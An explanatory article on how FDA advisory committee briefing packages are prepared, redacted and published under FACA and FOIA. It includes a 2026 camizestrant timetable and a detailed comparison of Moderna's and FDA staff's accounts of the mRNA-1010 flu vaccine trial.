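# FDA advisory committee briefing documents: public disclosure between the confidential drug file and the published summary

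## What FDA advisory committees do and where their briefing documents fit

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new drugs, vaccines and many medical devices in the United States. Before some of those decisions, it consults an advisory committee, a panel of mostly outside experts that normally meets in public and usually votes on questions from the agency. To prepare, members read a briefing package of background documents, usually including one from the sponsor (the company applying for approval) and one from FDA staff. Members receive the complete package, and the FDA posts a redacted version on its website shortly before the meeting. These meetings are often the agency's first public discussion of a new medical product, according to *Advisory Committees*, an undated FDA page for consumers.

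### From application to committee

After finishing its clinical trials, a sponsor files a new drug application (NDA) for most drugs, a biologics license application for vaccines and other biological products, or a premarket approval application for the highest-risk devices. The application file is very large. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the rule *Content and format of an NDA* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, calls for a summary, five or six technical sections, tables of data on individual patients, case report forms (the records that investigators keep on each participant), drug samples and the proposed labeling. The file also includes clinical study reports, which are the sponsor's full accounts of each trial and often run to thousands of pages. Even the summary must be about as detailed as a scientific journal article, according to the copy of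 the rule on CustomsMobile, a website that reprints federal regulations.

FDA physicians, statisticians, toxicologists and chemists then review the file. It contains data on individual patients, so they can rerun the sponsor's analyses and try others. *Committee Operations*, a chapter of the Institute of Medicine's 1992 study of the committees, sets out two criteria for the decision. There must be "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from adequate and well-controlled trials, and the product's benefits must outweigh its risks. Both leave room for judgement. Reviewers may accept every number in a trial report and still disagree about whether a small improvement on a laboratory measure justifies a rare but serious side effect.

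When the staff want outside advice on such a judgement, they can call a committee. The review division, the group of FDA staff responsible for that area of medicine, generally decides whether to do so. According to Chester's *Advisory Committees*, an undated article from the FDA's drug center, the division first reviews the application, then works out what expertise it needs and writes the briefing materials, presentations and questions. The division has therefore already formed a view of the evidence when it asks for advice, and its document in the briefing package lets the public see that view.

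Almost everything else in the file stays confidential while the decision is pending, partly because a competitor could use the formula or manufacturing process and because patients have a claim to privacy. Under the confidentiality provision for drugs in the Code of Federal Regulations (2001), the FDA may not release any data or information from an application, including clinical results, before it sends the approval letter, even if the sponsor has publicly disclosed that the application exists. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) has a matching provision for vaccines and other biological products. The one exception in both provisions allows the head of the agency to disclose a summary of selected safety and effectiveness data when the public needs it to consider a specific pending issue. The drug rule gives an open session of an advisory committee as an example.

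### The committees and their questions

The FDA turned to outside advisers in the 1960s because it lacked enough specialist staff. A 1962 law required it to judge drugs' effectiveness as well as their safety, and it had already approved thousands of drugs on safety alone. Expert panels under the National Academy of Sciences and the National Research Council reviewed more than 4,000 drug formulations between 1966 and 1970 (Daval and Kesselheim, 2023, *Building Public Trust in Scientific Decision Making through Expert Advisory Committees*). The agency later hired its own specialists but kept the advisers, organising them into standing committees in the 1970s. It now has 33 committees, most of which cover a single field such as cancer drugs. The medical devices committee is divided into 18 panels.

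Daval and Kesselheim identify four purposes for the committees in the academic literature: gathering information, transparency, credibility and accountability. Gathering information was the original purpose. The other three depend on people outside the agency being able to watch, and they probably do more to explain why the committees have survived even though the FDA has its own experts.

Most committee business, at least for drugs, concerns products that are not yet on the market. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, reviewed the minutes of the 18 human drug committees from 2010 to 2021 and sorted 409 meetings by the question put to the members.

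| Question before the committee | Meetings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Initial approval of a drug | 219 | 54% |
| New use for an approved drug | 59 | 14% |
| Safety action on an approved drug | 28 | 7% |
| Withdrawal of an accelerated approval | 8 | 2% |
| Other regulatory action | 11 | 3% |
| No vote on a regulatory action | 82 | 20% |
| Closed meeting, topic not public | 2 | under 1% |

For this total, Daval and colleagues counted a morning session on one drug and an afternoon session on another as two meetings, and they counted one gathering in 2021 as six because the members voted on six separate cancer indications. The figures leave out the vaccine and device committees.

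When a committee considers initial approval, the FDA may ask whether the evidence supports approval or whether the benefits outweigh the risks. In July 2026, for example, outside experts concluded that Capricor had not proved the benefits of deramiocel, its cell therapy for the heart disease that accompanies Duchenne muscular dystrophy (Fidler, 2026, *Capricor Duchenne cell therapy voted down by FDA panel*). Committees also advise on narrower questions before a decision. The Institute of Medicine found that the FDA's drug center asked for advice on trial design, dosing, whether to limit a drug to certain patients, and whether a surrogate endpoint (a laboratory or imaging measure that stands in for how patients feel or how long they live) was good enough.

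Committees consider different questions once a drug is on sale. A sponsor may want to market it for another disease or without a prescription, both of which Daval and colleagues count as new uses. A safety action may mean a stronger warning on the label, special conditions on prescribing, or removal from the market. The table lists accelerated approval separately because the FDA grants it on early evidence, typically a surrogate endpoint, and expects further trials to confirm the benefit. If those trials fail to confirm it, the agency may ask a committee whether the approval should stand.

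Of the 11 votes on other actions, ten concerned compounding, in which pharmacies mix drugs themselves, and the substances they may use for it. On a similar question in July 2026, a panel voted 8 to 6, with one abstention, to recommend two peptides for the list of permitted ingredients, according to RAPS's *FDA advisory committee backs two controversial peptides*. At the 82 meetings without a regulatory vote, members heard presentations and discussed general scientific matters, such as how to design studies for a class of drugs or how to test certain drugs in children.

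This advice does not bind the FDA. The agency usually follows the majority's recommendation, but it can approve a product that a committee opposed, turn down one that a committee endorsed, or, for most products, not convene a committee at all. It also chooses the questions that it puts to a committee.

### The two laws behind the public version

The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) of 1972 applies to advisory panels across the federal government. Daval and Kesselheim trace it to a worry in Congress that such panels had multiplied since the Second World War, that many were wasteful, and that some had improper influence over policy. The Act's remedies, codified in the United States Code's *Advisory committee procedures* (2022), include requiring agencies to announce meetings in advance, open them to the public, let interested people attend and speak or file statements, and keep detailed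 minutes. The Act also gives the public a right to inspect and copy the reports, studies, working papers and other documents that an agency makes available to a committee. An agency head who wants to close part of a meeting must give the reasons in writing. Chester writes that the drug center closes meetings only when the agenda includes trade secrets or confidential commercial information.

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) to expose influence on agencies, and making drug evidence public is largely a by-product. Under FACA, a sponsor's trial results become public because the FDA has shown them to a committee. If the FDA decides without consulting a committee, FACA gives outsiders no right to see them.

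The Act makes the right to inspect documents "subject to section 552", the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). FOIA lets anyone request records from a federal agency and lists exemptions for records the agency may withhold. The exemptions that matter most here protect trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and personal privacy. The FDA publishes briefing packages without waiting for a request, to comply with FACA, and uses FOIA's exemptions to decide what to black out. Its guidance to sponsors, FDA's *Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008), is still on the agency's list of *Advisory Committee Guidance Documents*. In broad terms, it treats summaries and analyses of safety and effectiveness data as public, and raw data and manufacturing details as exempt. Committee members also see the exempt material, but they may not discuss it in open session.

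The FDA acknowledges in the guidance that some of the information it releases in this way might have counted as confidential commercial information earlier in a product's development. Its justification is that committee members often cannot judge the product without the information, and sponsors know that the discussion will be public. When the agency calls a meeting, it can therefore publish results that it would otherwise have kept confidential until approval, because they bear on the question before the committee.

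### Seven layers of disclosure

Evidence about a product reaches different readers through several documents, including the briefing package. The table lists these documents from the fullest record to the thinnest. The order does not strictly follow length, since an approval package can be longer than the briefing package listed above it.

| Layer | What it contains | Who sees it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
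| Confidential application | Clinical study reports, patient data, manufacturing details | The sponsor and the FDA | From filing onward |
| Complete briefing package | The sponsor's and FDA staff's accounts of the issues for the meeting, unredacted | Committee members as well | Usually two to three weeks before the meeting |
| Public briefing package | The same documents without the exempt information | Anyone | At least two full business days before the meeting |
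| Approval package | The FDA's own reviews of the product | Anyone | After approval |
| Label | Approved uses, doses, warnings and a short account of the main trials | Anyone, chiefly prescribers and patients | At approval, with later revisions |
| Journal article | The authors' account, usually of one trial | The journal's readers | Before or after the decision, or never |
| Press release | Headline results that the sponsor has selected | Investors, reporters and the public | Often as soon as the sponsor has first results |

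The press release, at the bottom of the table, is often the first of the seven to reach the public. Journal articles may also come out before the FDA decides. But sponsors write the press releases, and they or their investigators usually write the articles. The FDA's reviews and the label it has agreed to become public only with the approval. The briefing package comes out between the two, while the decision is still open, and the FDA posts the sponsor's case and its own staff's assessment at the same time.

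The length of that interval depends on the vote. Among the new drugs in the 2010–2021 sample that were approved, Daval and colleagues found a median of 74 days between a favourable vote and approval, and the middle half of cases fell between 48 and 147 days. The public could therefore typically read a briefing package about ten weeks before an approval package existed. When the committee had voted against a drug that the FDA eventually approved, the median was 700 days.

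In June 2026, for example, the meeting documents for a Moderna flu vaccine were public two days before a committee was due to discuss it, so Alvarado (2026), in *FDA staff scrutinizes evidence supporting Moderna’s flu vaccine*, could report the shortcomings that agency scientists saw in the company's data. Under the ordinary confidentiality rule, readers could not have learned of those criticisms from the agency's own reviews until the vaccine was licensed.

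For a product already on sale, the approval package and the label come first, and the briefing package precedes a later decision, such as a new warning or a withdrawal. The painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) left the market in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. Daval and Kesselheim, citing the political scientist Susan Moffitt, write that two committee meetings had already led to the first reports in the popular press linking the drug to heart problems.

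If the FDA declines to approve an application in its present form, it sends the sponsor a complete response letter explaining why, and there is no approval package or approved label. The briefing package may then remain the most detailed official public account of the evidence.

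## How a briefing package is written, redacted and published

The FDA's guidance to sponsors, *Preparation and Public Availability of Information Given to Advisory Committee Members* (August 2008), explains how a briefing package gets from the company and the review staff to the agency's website. The agency still treats the guidance as current. Its web page lists it as final, and a draft guidance on a newer format for cancer drugs (FDA, 2024) refers sponsors back to the 2008 timetable for most deadlines. In *Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee; Notice of Meeting* (2026), the FDA repeats its promise to post background materials no later than two business days before a meeting.

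The guidance does not bind the FDA or companies, and its one penalty is for missing the deadline. The FDA does not intend to send a sponsor's late document to committee members, so they will not consider it before the meeting.

### Two timetables

The guidance sets two timetables, both counted in business days before the meeting. A sponsor follows the longer one if it believes FOIA exempts any part of its document from disclosure, and the shorter one if it is willing to make the whole document public.

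The table applies both to a real meeting. On Thursday 30 April 2026, the Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee, which covers cancer drugs, considered camizestrant, AstraZeneca's tablet for a form of advanced breast cancer. The dates are counted back from that Thursday, leaving out weekends and the federal holiday on 16 February.

| Business days before | Date | Sponsor claims no secrets | Sponsor claims secrets |
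|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 11 February | FDA notifies the sponsor | FDA notifies the sponsor |
| 42 | 3 March | Sponsor is still writing | Sponsor submits a complete and a redacted version |
| 34 | 13 March | Sponsor is still writing | FDA accepts or disputes the redactions |
| 33 to 29 | 16 to 20 March | Sponsor is still writing | FDA and sponsor discuss disputed redactions |
| 28 | 23 March | Sponsor is still writing | FDA gives its final decision on the sponsor's document |
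| 22 | 31 March | Sponsor submits one releasable version | Sponsor submits its final version or versions |
| 21 to 14 | 1 to 10 April | FDA sends complete documents to members, and its own redacted document to the sponsor | The same |
| 13 to 9 | 13 to 17 April | Sponsor checks the FDA's document for confidential information | The same |
| 7 | 21 April | FDA settles any dispute over its own document and hands the files over for posting | The same |
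| 2 | 28 April | FDA posts both documents | The same |

The FDA (2026) dated its first release of the camizestrant document 28 April. This posting date is the only date on record, and the others are calculated from the guidance. AstraZeneca and the FDA used a single shared document, a format that has its own deadline for the sponsor's part.

On day 55 of the countdown to the meeting, the FDA tells the sponsor that a committee will take up an issue that concerns it, explains the focus of the meeting and may suggest what to cover. A sponsor that does not claim any of its information is secret then has until day 22 to write its briefing document, which it marks as available for public release. FDA staff accept that marking. They check that the document is complete and black out anything that would invade a patient's privacy, but they do not look for trade secrets the company may have left in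 by mistake.

A sponsor that wants to keep material confidential has to finish its package by day 42, which leaves time to settle disputes over redactions. It submits a complete version and a redacted one, with a detailed explanation of why FOIA allows each redaction. The FDA suggests that the sponsor also tell readers of the public version how much is missing, with a note such as "five pages have been removed". The agency's disclosure staff examine both versions, while its reviewers get the complete one. After the FDA gives its final decision at day 28, the sponsor may remove material but may not add any.

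A sponsor that claims no confidential information gets 20 more business days to prepare its document. Counting from the notice at day 55, it has 33 business days, until day 22, to prepare a fully releasable document, but only 13, until day 42, to prepare one with redactions. The FDA intends this as an incentive. In its guidance, it "strongly" encourages fully releasable documents and points out that they give sponsors more time. The extra time helps because the agency's reviewers are still working on the application, so a document finished at day 22 can respond to concerns that nobody had raised by day 42.

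However, a sponsor can qualify for the later deadline either by agreeing to disclose a sensitive passage or by leaving it out, so a package without redactions may contain less information.

From day 22 onward, both kinds of sponsor follow the same steps. The FDA sends the sponsor the agency's document so that the company can look for confidential information, and the company has no right to rewrite the agency's conclusions. But the company learns what the reviewers think of its product at least 12 business days before the public can, which gives it time to prepare answers for the meeting.

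The FDA has shortened this process in an emergency. According to Citeline's trade-press report *COVID-19 Vaccine EUA Process Compresses Advisory Committee Prep Too*, companies seeking emergency authorisation for a COVID-19 vaccine had to submit their briefing materials and slides with the request, and the agency did not appear interested in the usual back-and-forth over redactions.

### What the FDA releases and what it withholds

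The guidance lists information that the FDA will usually release and, separately, information that it will usually withhold. The agency describes both lists as "neither exhaustive nor absolute". A sponsor can keep an item on the first list out of the public version if it demonstrates that disclosure is likely to cause substantial competitive harm.

| Subject | Normally released | Normally withheld |
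|---|---|---|
| Trials in patients | Summaries of safety and effectiveness data and of adverse reactions, with written analysis | Raw data |
| Laboratory and animal studies | Summaries of safety and effectiveness data | Raw data |
| Methods | Protocols or summaries of them, statistical protocols and analyses | None listed |
| The product | A general description of how it works and performs | Formulation that is not in the labeling; engineering details and proprietary characteristics outside both the proposed labeling and the agenda |
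| Manufacturing and business | None listed | Manufacturing processes, quality control, suppliers, customers, costs, inventory, product failure rates |
| Proposed labeling | Uses, dosage, warnings and precautions | None listed |
| Individuals | None listed | Anything that would be an unwarranted invasion of privacy |
| Other | Literature references, slides included in the package, anything the sponsor has already made public | None listed |

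The distinction between summaries and raw data determines most of what outsiders learn about a trial. FDA's *Disclosing Information Provided to Advisory Committees* (1999), an early draft of these procedures, gives a commercial reason for the distinction. A competitor might use full reports of safety and effectiveness data to support approval of its own product, but it could not use a summary that way.

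The FDA has since allowed more disclosure. In the 1999 draft, it counted any data presented patient by patient as raw. Under the 2008 definition, raw data means a complete set of case report forms, case report tabulations or line listings (tables with a row for each patient or event). A summary may describe what happened to one person, so a public package can include an account of a single patient's death if it protects the patient's privacy. It will not normally include the full data set, which an outside statistician would need to repeat the analysis. The FDA also dropped reports of unpublished studies from its list of withheld items between 1999 and 2008.

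Much of the material in the "normally released" column would be secret at any other time. Under the guidance, which puts the regulations' narrow exception for pending issues into practice, the FDA may release such information at the time of the meeting if it is "germane to the issues to be discussed".

Under this rule, the same summary of side effects can be confidential in January and public in April. The information must also be relevant to the committee's discussion. If the committee will discuss only the dose for children, results that have no bearing on that question do not pass the test. Sponsors should not include them anyway, since the FDA tells sponsors to keep to the issue before the committee. The agency writes the questions, so it has considerable influence over how much of an application becomes public.

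### What happens to the withheld passages

The FDA marks the exempt passages in the members' complete copies and reminds members in writing not to discuss those passages in open session. A member whose main doubt rests on a manufacturing detail, for example, may have to state a conclusion publicly without giving that reason.

The restriction also applies to the sponsor, which should not cite a figure in open session after persuading the FDA to redact it. If a sponsor plans to present a figure in open session, it will have trouble claiming that the figure is confidential. This probably discourages redaction of favourable trial results, because sponsors want to use them in public to persuade the committee.

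If the FDA rejects a proposed redaction, the sponsor can accept the decision and submit final documents that comply with it, or it can delete the passage so that neither the committee nor the public reads it in the sponsor's document. Deleting the passage may leave the committee with less evidence than the sponsor was at first willing to show it, although the FDA can still raise the matter in its own document.

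The sponsor's remaining option is to ask a federal court to stop the release of a passage in either document. The FDA will not release the disputed information while the case continues, and it may postpone the meeting. The FDA explained in the 1999 draft that a later meeting would mean extending the time allotted to the review, so a sponsor that sues risks delaying its own product, which could be expensive.

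### Inside the two documents

In the sponsor's document, the company argues for its product, using the kinds of summaries, protocols and analyses listed in the table. The FDA tells companies to leave out misleading or promotional statements, such as claims that go beyond a study's conclusions. The agency's own document includes much of the same information, such as the trial's design, endpoints (the outcomes it measured) and enrollment criteria, along with the reviewers' assessment of the results.

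The FDA posts the sponsor's document on its website with a notice that the statements are the sponsor's, that the FDA "does not necessarily agree" with them, and that it has not made a final determination. The agency also reserves the right to post a correction if it finds something promotional or misleading.

For cancer drugs, the FDA has been moving toward a single document in which the sponsor and the agency both give their positions. It first tried the format on 17 December 2019 and had used it for 13 products or topics at eight meetings by December 2024, according to FDA's *Project Point/Counterpoint*. With separate documents, committee members read the same description of a trial twice and must switch between them to compare positions on each issue. The joint document gives the background and data once and sets the sponsor's position on an issue next to the FDA's.

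The sponsor fills in an FDA template, using no more than 35 pages plus 20 pages of appendices, and returns it at least eight weeks before the meeting. FDA staff then add their assessment in separate sections, which the sponsor sees only when the document is final. Neither side edits the other's text, and they do not exchange drafts.

For the April 2026 meeting, the eight-week deadline for the joint format fell on 5 March, 40 business days before the meeting. That is two business days later than the deadline for a sponsor that claims secrets and 18 earlier than the deadline for one that claims none. A sponsor that chooses the joint format therefore gives up most of the extra time a fully releasable document would have allowed.

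The corrections that the FDA (2026) posted to the camizestrant document illustrate the exchange between the agency and the company. AstraZeneca wanted doctors to switch patients to its drug as soon as a test found a mutation in the ESR1 gene, before scans showed the cancer growing. One of its figures described patients whose mutation doctors had found "during" their first treatment. The FDA objected in its section, and AstraZeneca then changed the figure's title to say that detection came before the second treatment began. The FDA agreed with the correction and explained that, outside clinical trials, doctors do not test for the mutation repeatedly but look for it when the first treatment has stopped working.

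The FDA also corrected its own sections. It had written that it "cautioned" AstraZeneca that the switching strategy would need justification, and replaced this with a milder statement that it had asked for a rationale.

Richard Pazdur, who then headed the FDA's Oncology Center of Excellence, wanted the joint document to become standard. He told companies that declined it to be ready to explain why, according to Citeline's *US FDA Expects Joint AdComm Briefing Document, Oncology Chief Says*. Most other drug offices at the agency were likely to keep separate documents, according to Citeline's *Point-Counterpoint*, and Caleb Alexander, a former member of the committee for neurological drugs, called the joint document risky, citing the experience with Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab (Aduhelm).

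This concern has some merit because the sponsor's description of the disease and the trial comes before the FDA's on every issue, and a hurried reader may assume that a document with both names on it represents agreement. The ban on joint drafting reduces this risk, and the side-by-side positions make disagreements easier to find. The format remains optional, and the FDA web page *Combined Food and Drug Administration and Sponsor Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee Briefing* (2024) still labels the guidance on it a draft.

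### From 24 hours to two days

The consumer group Public Citizen sued the FDA in January 1999 to make it release briefing materials before meetings. That November, the agency's drug center adopted a policy, *Disclosure of Materials Provided to Advisory Committees* (1999), for meetings from 1 January 2000. The FDA interpreted FACA in that policy as requiring release "before or at the time of" the meeting, whenever practicable and subject to FOIA's exemptions, and it still does. Under that interpretation, the FDA could comply by handing out the documents at the meeting, and any earlier release is its own commitment.

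Under the settlement, the FDA agreed to release the materials 24 hours before a meeting. Public Citizen's *After Being Pressured, FDA Posts Committee Materials on Web* (2001) dates the agreement to January 2000. A trade report, Informa Pharma Intelligence's *Public Citizen/FDA Settlement Will Speed Access To Advisory Committee Info*, describes an agreement reached on 6 July that covered "non-confidential meetings", so the parties may have settled in stages.

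The lawsuit also had an effect that Public Citizen probably did not want. If the public can read whatever a committee receives, the FDA has a reason to send the committee less. Nancy Smith, an FDA office director, told a meeting of regulatory professionals that the agency would ask its committees more directed questions to reduce the amount of information from applications that it gave them, Informa Pharma Intelligence reported.

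The draft procedures of December 1999 had the main features of the present system. A sponsor with a fully releasable document submitted it at day 22, and a sponsor that claimed secrets submitted two versions at day 48. The draft applied only to the drug center, and the FDA issued similar drafts for biological products and devices in 2001. In February 2007 the FDA proposed a version for the whole agency that doubled the lead time for posting to two business days, according to Citeline's *FDA Aims To Up Transparency By Making Panel Materials Public Sooner*. The final guidance took effect on 5 August 2008, and the FDA announced it in the same pages of the Federal Register as its *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008). The final guidance kept the two-day lead time and moved the deadline for sponsors with secrets from day 48 to day 42.

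In both the 1999 and 2008 timetables, the FDA settles the last redactions and hands the files over for posting at day 7. The FDA gave the public an extra day with the files by shortening the wait before posting, so neither the sponsor nor the reviewers had to finish earlier.

### Is two days enough?

The camizestrant document appeared on a Tuesday for a meeting that Thursday. In its 2008 guidance, the FDA promised two "full" business days, but it left out the word "full" in its 2026 notice. Anyone who found the document on Tuesday afternoon had little more than one business day to read it before the meeting. The committee was also due to discuss a second AstraZeneca drug, Truqap, later that Thursday.

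*Optimizing the Food and Drug Administration’s Use* (Steinbrook, 2024) describes public packages as running to "dozens if not hundreds of pages" and requiring careful study. Steinbrook submitted these comments to the agency as director of Public Citizen's Health Research Group, which often speaks at the open public hearing, the part of a meeting set aside for outsiders. He wrote that speakers must often submit their slides on the day the package comes out. He asked for publication five to seven business days before the meeting, with at least two full business days for speakers to prepare slides.

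The deadlines for taking part come even earlier. To speak on 30 April, people had to apply by 8 April and describe the general nature of their evidence or arguments, 20 days before they could read the package. The FDA accepted written comments until the end of 29 April, but only those received by 16 April went to the committee. Anyone who found a mistake in the camizestrant document when it was published could therefore tell the FDA, but could not send the members a written comment through the docket.

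Professionals who already follow a drug, such as specialist reporters, can find the FDA's criticisms within two days because the agency states them in the briefing document. Fierce Pharma's *FDA flags concerns for AstraZeneca's camizestrant, Truqap ahead of advisory committee meeting* reported before the committee met that the FDA thought Truqap's benefit in prostate cancer might be too small. Working out whether such a criticism is correct takes longer, since it may mean reading the protocol, comparing earlier trials and consulting a statistician. Few academics or patient groups could do that in two days unless they had already been working on the subject. Committee members have the complete documents for at least 14 business days before the meeting.

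The FDA argues that the more time it needs for redaction, the sooner the sponsor has to write, possibly before reviewers have identified the issues the committee will need to discuss. This is a reasonable argument against moving the day-22 deadline, but it does not explain why documents ready for posting at day 7 should stay private until day 2. If the documents for the April 2026 meeting had been published at day 7, readers would have had them from 21 April. This would have met Steinbrook's request without anyone having to write sooner.

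There may be practical reasons for the wait. Staff have to prepare the files for the website, and when the camizestrant document went up in April 2026, they had not finished the version for people who use assistive technology. A sponsor also needs time to go to court before publication, but only if it loses a dispute over the FDA's document at day 7.

The FDA has published sooner when it could. In May 2001, it posted materials nine days before a meeting on the safety of the blood pressure drug Cardura, as Public Citizen noted with approval. That meeting concerned a citizen petition about a drug already on the market, so there was probably less to redact. In its 2008 guidance, the FDA says it will try to post earlier when the documents contain nothing that could be confidential, which it expects mainly for meetings on general policy. It makes no such commitment when a sponsor waives all confidentiality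 claims for a new drug, so the public still has two business days to read the documents, even though the sponsor gets 20 more business days to write its own.

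## What the packages disclose that other public documents do not

Press releases, trial registries and journal articles often make a trial's results public before a committee meets, but none of them includes the FDA's opinion of the results. The briefing package contains both that opinion and the sponsor's case, and it stays public even if the agency never approves the product.

### Eight documents compared

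The table shows what each document typically contains. A trial registry is a public database, such as the US government's ClinicalTrials.gov, where sponsors describe a trial and later post summary results. Contents vary between products, and the contents of the briefing package also depend on the question before the committee.

| Document | Protocol | Planned outcomes, including failed ones | Subgroups | Adverse events | FDA criticism and reanalysis | Unapproved products |
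|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing package | Summary | Those that bear on the meeting | Those that bear on the meeting | Summaries, some individual cases | Yes | If a committee considers them |
| Press release | Little | Sponsor's choice | Sponsor's choice | Brief summary | No | If the sponsor issues one |
| Journal article | Methods, sometimes the full protocol | Usually the main ones | Authors' choice | Tables | No | If the authors publish |
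| Registry entry | Outline, sometimes the full protocol | Registered outcomes | Few | Tables | No | Yes, sometimes after a long delay |
| Label | Outline | Main ones | Some | Common and serious reactions | No | No |
| Approval package | Summary | Most | Many | Detailed | Yes | No |
| Complete response letter | Only points behind the refusal | Only points behind the refusal | Only points behind the refusal | Only points behind the refusal | Reasons for the refusal | Yes |
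| Clinical study report | Full | All | All planned ones | All | No | Exists, but is rarely public |

Some other document covers almost every item in more detail than the briefing package does. The approval package usually has longer FDA reviews, and the clinical study report covers every planned outcome. But outsiders can seldom get the clinical study report, and a product the FDA rejects never has an approval package. Doctors may still want to know what happened in the rejected product's trials, since the company may reapply or a competitor may be testing a similar drug.

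A briefing package also makes the company's and the FDA's accounts easier to compare. Both discuss the same trials and are written for the same readers before the same meeting, whereas a company's press release and an FDA review may come out a year apart and cover different analyses. Many of the disagreements between the two sides are about which results matter, and a reader with only one of the documents could easily miss them.

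### Moderna's flu vaccine

On 18 June 2026, the FDA's vaccine committee considered mRNA-1010, a seasonal flu vaccine that Moderna proposed to sell as mFlusiva. The vaccine contains messenger RNA, which the body's cells use to make a flu protein that the immune system learns to recognise. Most flu vaccines are made from virus grown in chicken eggs. Moderna wanted traditional approval for adults aged 50 to 64 and accelerated approval for those aged 65 and over.

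Moderna set out its case in *mRNA-1010 Influenza Vaccine for Adults ≥50 Years Old* (2026), which it marked as available for public release. FDA staff wrote a separate briefing document (FDA, 2026). Each document is more than 90 pages long.

The main trial enrolled 40,805 adults aged 50 and over at 301 sites in 11 countries. Half received Moderna's vaccine and half a licensed standard-dose vaccine, and investigators followed them through the 2024–25 flu season. In the main analysis, 411 of 20,179 participants in the Moderna group developed a flu-like illness that a laboratory test confirmed as influenza, compared with 557 of 20,124 in the other group.

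Both documents report this as relative vaccine efficacy, which is 100 × (1 − hazard ratio). The hazard ratio compares the rates at which people in the two groups fell ill. Relative efficacy was 26.6% (95% confidence interval, 16.7% to 35.4%). In absolute terms, there were about seven fewer cases for every 1,000 people vaccinated.

| Issue | Moderna | FDA staff |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 26.6%, meeting the highest success criterion | The same, but from a single flu season |
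| Stricter definition of flu | 23.5%, consistent with the main result | 23.5%, missing the highest success criterion |
| People at high risk of severe flu | Consistent with the overall result | 22.3%, against 32.1% in people not at high risk |
| Frailty among those 65 and over | About a quarter vulnerable or frail | Fewer than 1% moderately or severely frail |
| Influenza B | 29.1%, with uncertainty similar to that for two licensed vaccines | 29.1%, with an interval from −18.5% to 57.5% |
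| Antibodies in those 65 and over | Superior to a high-dose vaccine | Superior, but the laboratory test may have favoured Moderna |
| Deaths in four pooled trials | Similar overall | 102 against 97 overall, but 23 against 9 from unspecified causes |

The figures in the FDA's and Moderna's documents rarely conflict, because FDA staff adapted their main efficacy tables from Moderna's clinical study report. Moderna credited its chart of the main result to a separate 2026 publication, so that result was not new, and some of the other numbers may also have been public. The FDA's document added the staff's interpretation of the numbers.

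The result for the stricter definition of flu shows how a company can report a failed test without drawing attention to it. The trial had nine statistical tests, three for each of three outcomes, in a fixed order that ended at the first failure. For each outcome, the lower end of the confidence interval had to be above −10% to show that Moderna's vaccine was not much worse than the standard one, above 0% to show that it was better, and above 9.1% to show that it was better by a clear margin.

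The main outcome passed all three tests. The next outcome counted only people with a raised temperature and a cough or sore throat. Its interval began at 9.0%, a tenth of a percentage point too low to pass the last test. Under the trial's rules, that failure ruled out formal tests of the remaining outcome, illness from flu strains that matched the vaccine.

In its summary, Moderna wrote that the trial "successfully met all protocol-prespecified efficacy criteria". That is true of the main outcome but not of the stricter one. The company printed the interval, so a reader who knew the 9.1% threshold could have spotted the failure. FDA staff marked the failure with a cross in their main results table. A miss this small is almost no evidence of whether the vaccine works, but the same wording could hide a much larger one.

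The disagreement about who took part in the trial matters more. About a quarter of the participants aged 65 and over were vulnerable or frail on the investigators' scale, as Moderna correctly says, but most of those were only vulnerable or mildly frail, and the trial excluded people with weakened immune systems. FDA staff also noted that 57% of participants had a high-risk condition, compared with 78% to 93% of the US population in the relevant age groups, although part of that difference may come from how researchers define high risk.

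Efficacy was lower in the high-risk participants. The confidence intervals overlapped and the trial was too small to settle the question, so the staff advised caution. But they thought the direction of the difference suggested the trial might overstate how well the vaccine would work in the general population.

Moderna had the better argument on influenza B. Only 60 participants caught it, too few to show a benefit. Moderna pointed out that the intervals for influenza B also included zero in the trials of Fluzone High-Dose and Flublok, two licensed vaccines that US health officials prefer for older adults. The FDA had still given both vaccines full approval. Without the sponsor's document, a reader might have mistaken an ordinary limitation of flu trials for a weakness of this vaccine.

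Moderna's document also breaks down a favorable efficacy figure that news coverage of the vote repeated. Efficacy against illness that led to a hospital, emergency room or urgent care visit was 47.9%, based on 64 people. Most of them went to urgent care clinics, and only 12 were hospital inpatients, four in the Moderna group and eight in the other group.

### The antibody test and the unexplained deaths

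The main trial compared Moderna's vaccine with a standard-dose vaccine, but US health officials recommend stronger vaccines for people aged 65 and over. The case for accelerated approval in this age group therefore depended on another trial, in which 2,992 older adults received either a four-strain version of Moderna's vaccine or Fluzone High-Dose. Investigators measured antibody levels after four weeks and did not count flu cases. Moderna's vaccine produced higher levels against all four strains.

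FDA staff identified a possible bias in the laboratory test. Flu viruses mutate as they adapt to growing in eggs, so an egg-based vaccine may produce antibodies that fit virus grown in other cells slightly less well. The laboratory had tested every blood sample against cell-grown virus that matched Moderna's vaccine. The staff wrote that this could systematically favour mFlusiva, especially for the H3N2 strain, where egg mutations are most common. They acknowledged that cell-grown virus is generally closer to the flu people catch, which is a reasonable defence of Moderna's choice.

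This mattered because antibody levels were the main evidence for the older group, but the staff were still studying the effect and described their analysis as "outside the scope of this briefing document". The committee had to judge whether the antibody results predicted a real benefit without knowing how large the bias might be.

Moderna described deaths and other serious adverse events as similar between the groups. FDA staff agreed about the totals. Across four trials with about 36,000 people in each group, 102 people died after receiving Moderna's vaccine and 97 after receiving another vaccine. But the staff found 23 deaths with no specified cause in the Moderna group and 9 in the other. When they included sudden deaths, the numbers were 29 and 12.

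The FDA's document gives the reasoning needed to interpret those numbers, which would be alarming on their own in a press release. Only three of the 29 deaths and two of the 12 came within 28 days of vaccination, and the rest showed no pattern over time. Nearly all of those who died had several existing illnesses. Deaths from heart disease were somewhat less common in the Moderna group, at 24 against 30. The staff concluded that the vaccine was unlikely to have caused the imbalance, although nobody had performed autopsies in the Moderna group.

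Chance is a plausible explanation, because the staff compared many types of serious adverse event, and some will differ between groups even if the vaccines are equally safe. The confidence interval for the difference excluded zero for six types, and only three of those were more common with Moderna's vaccine.

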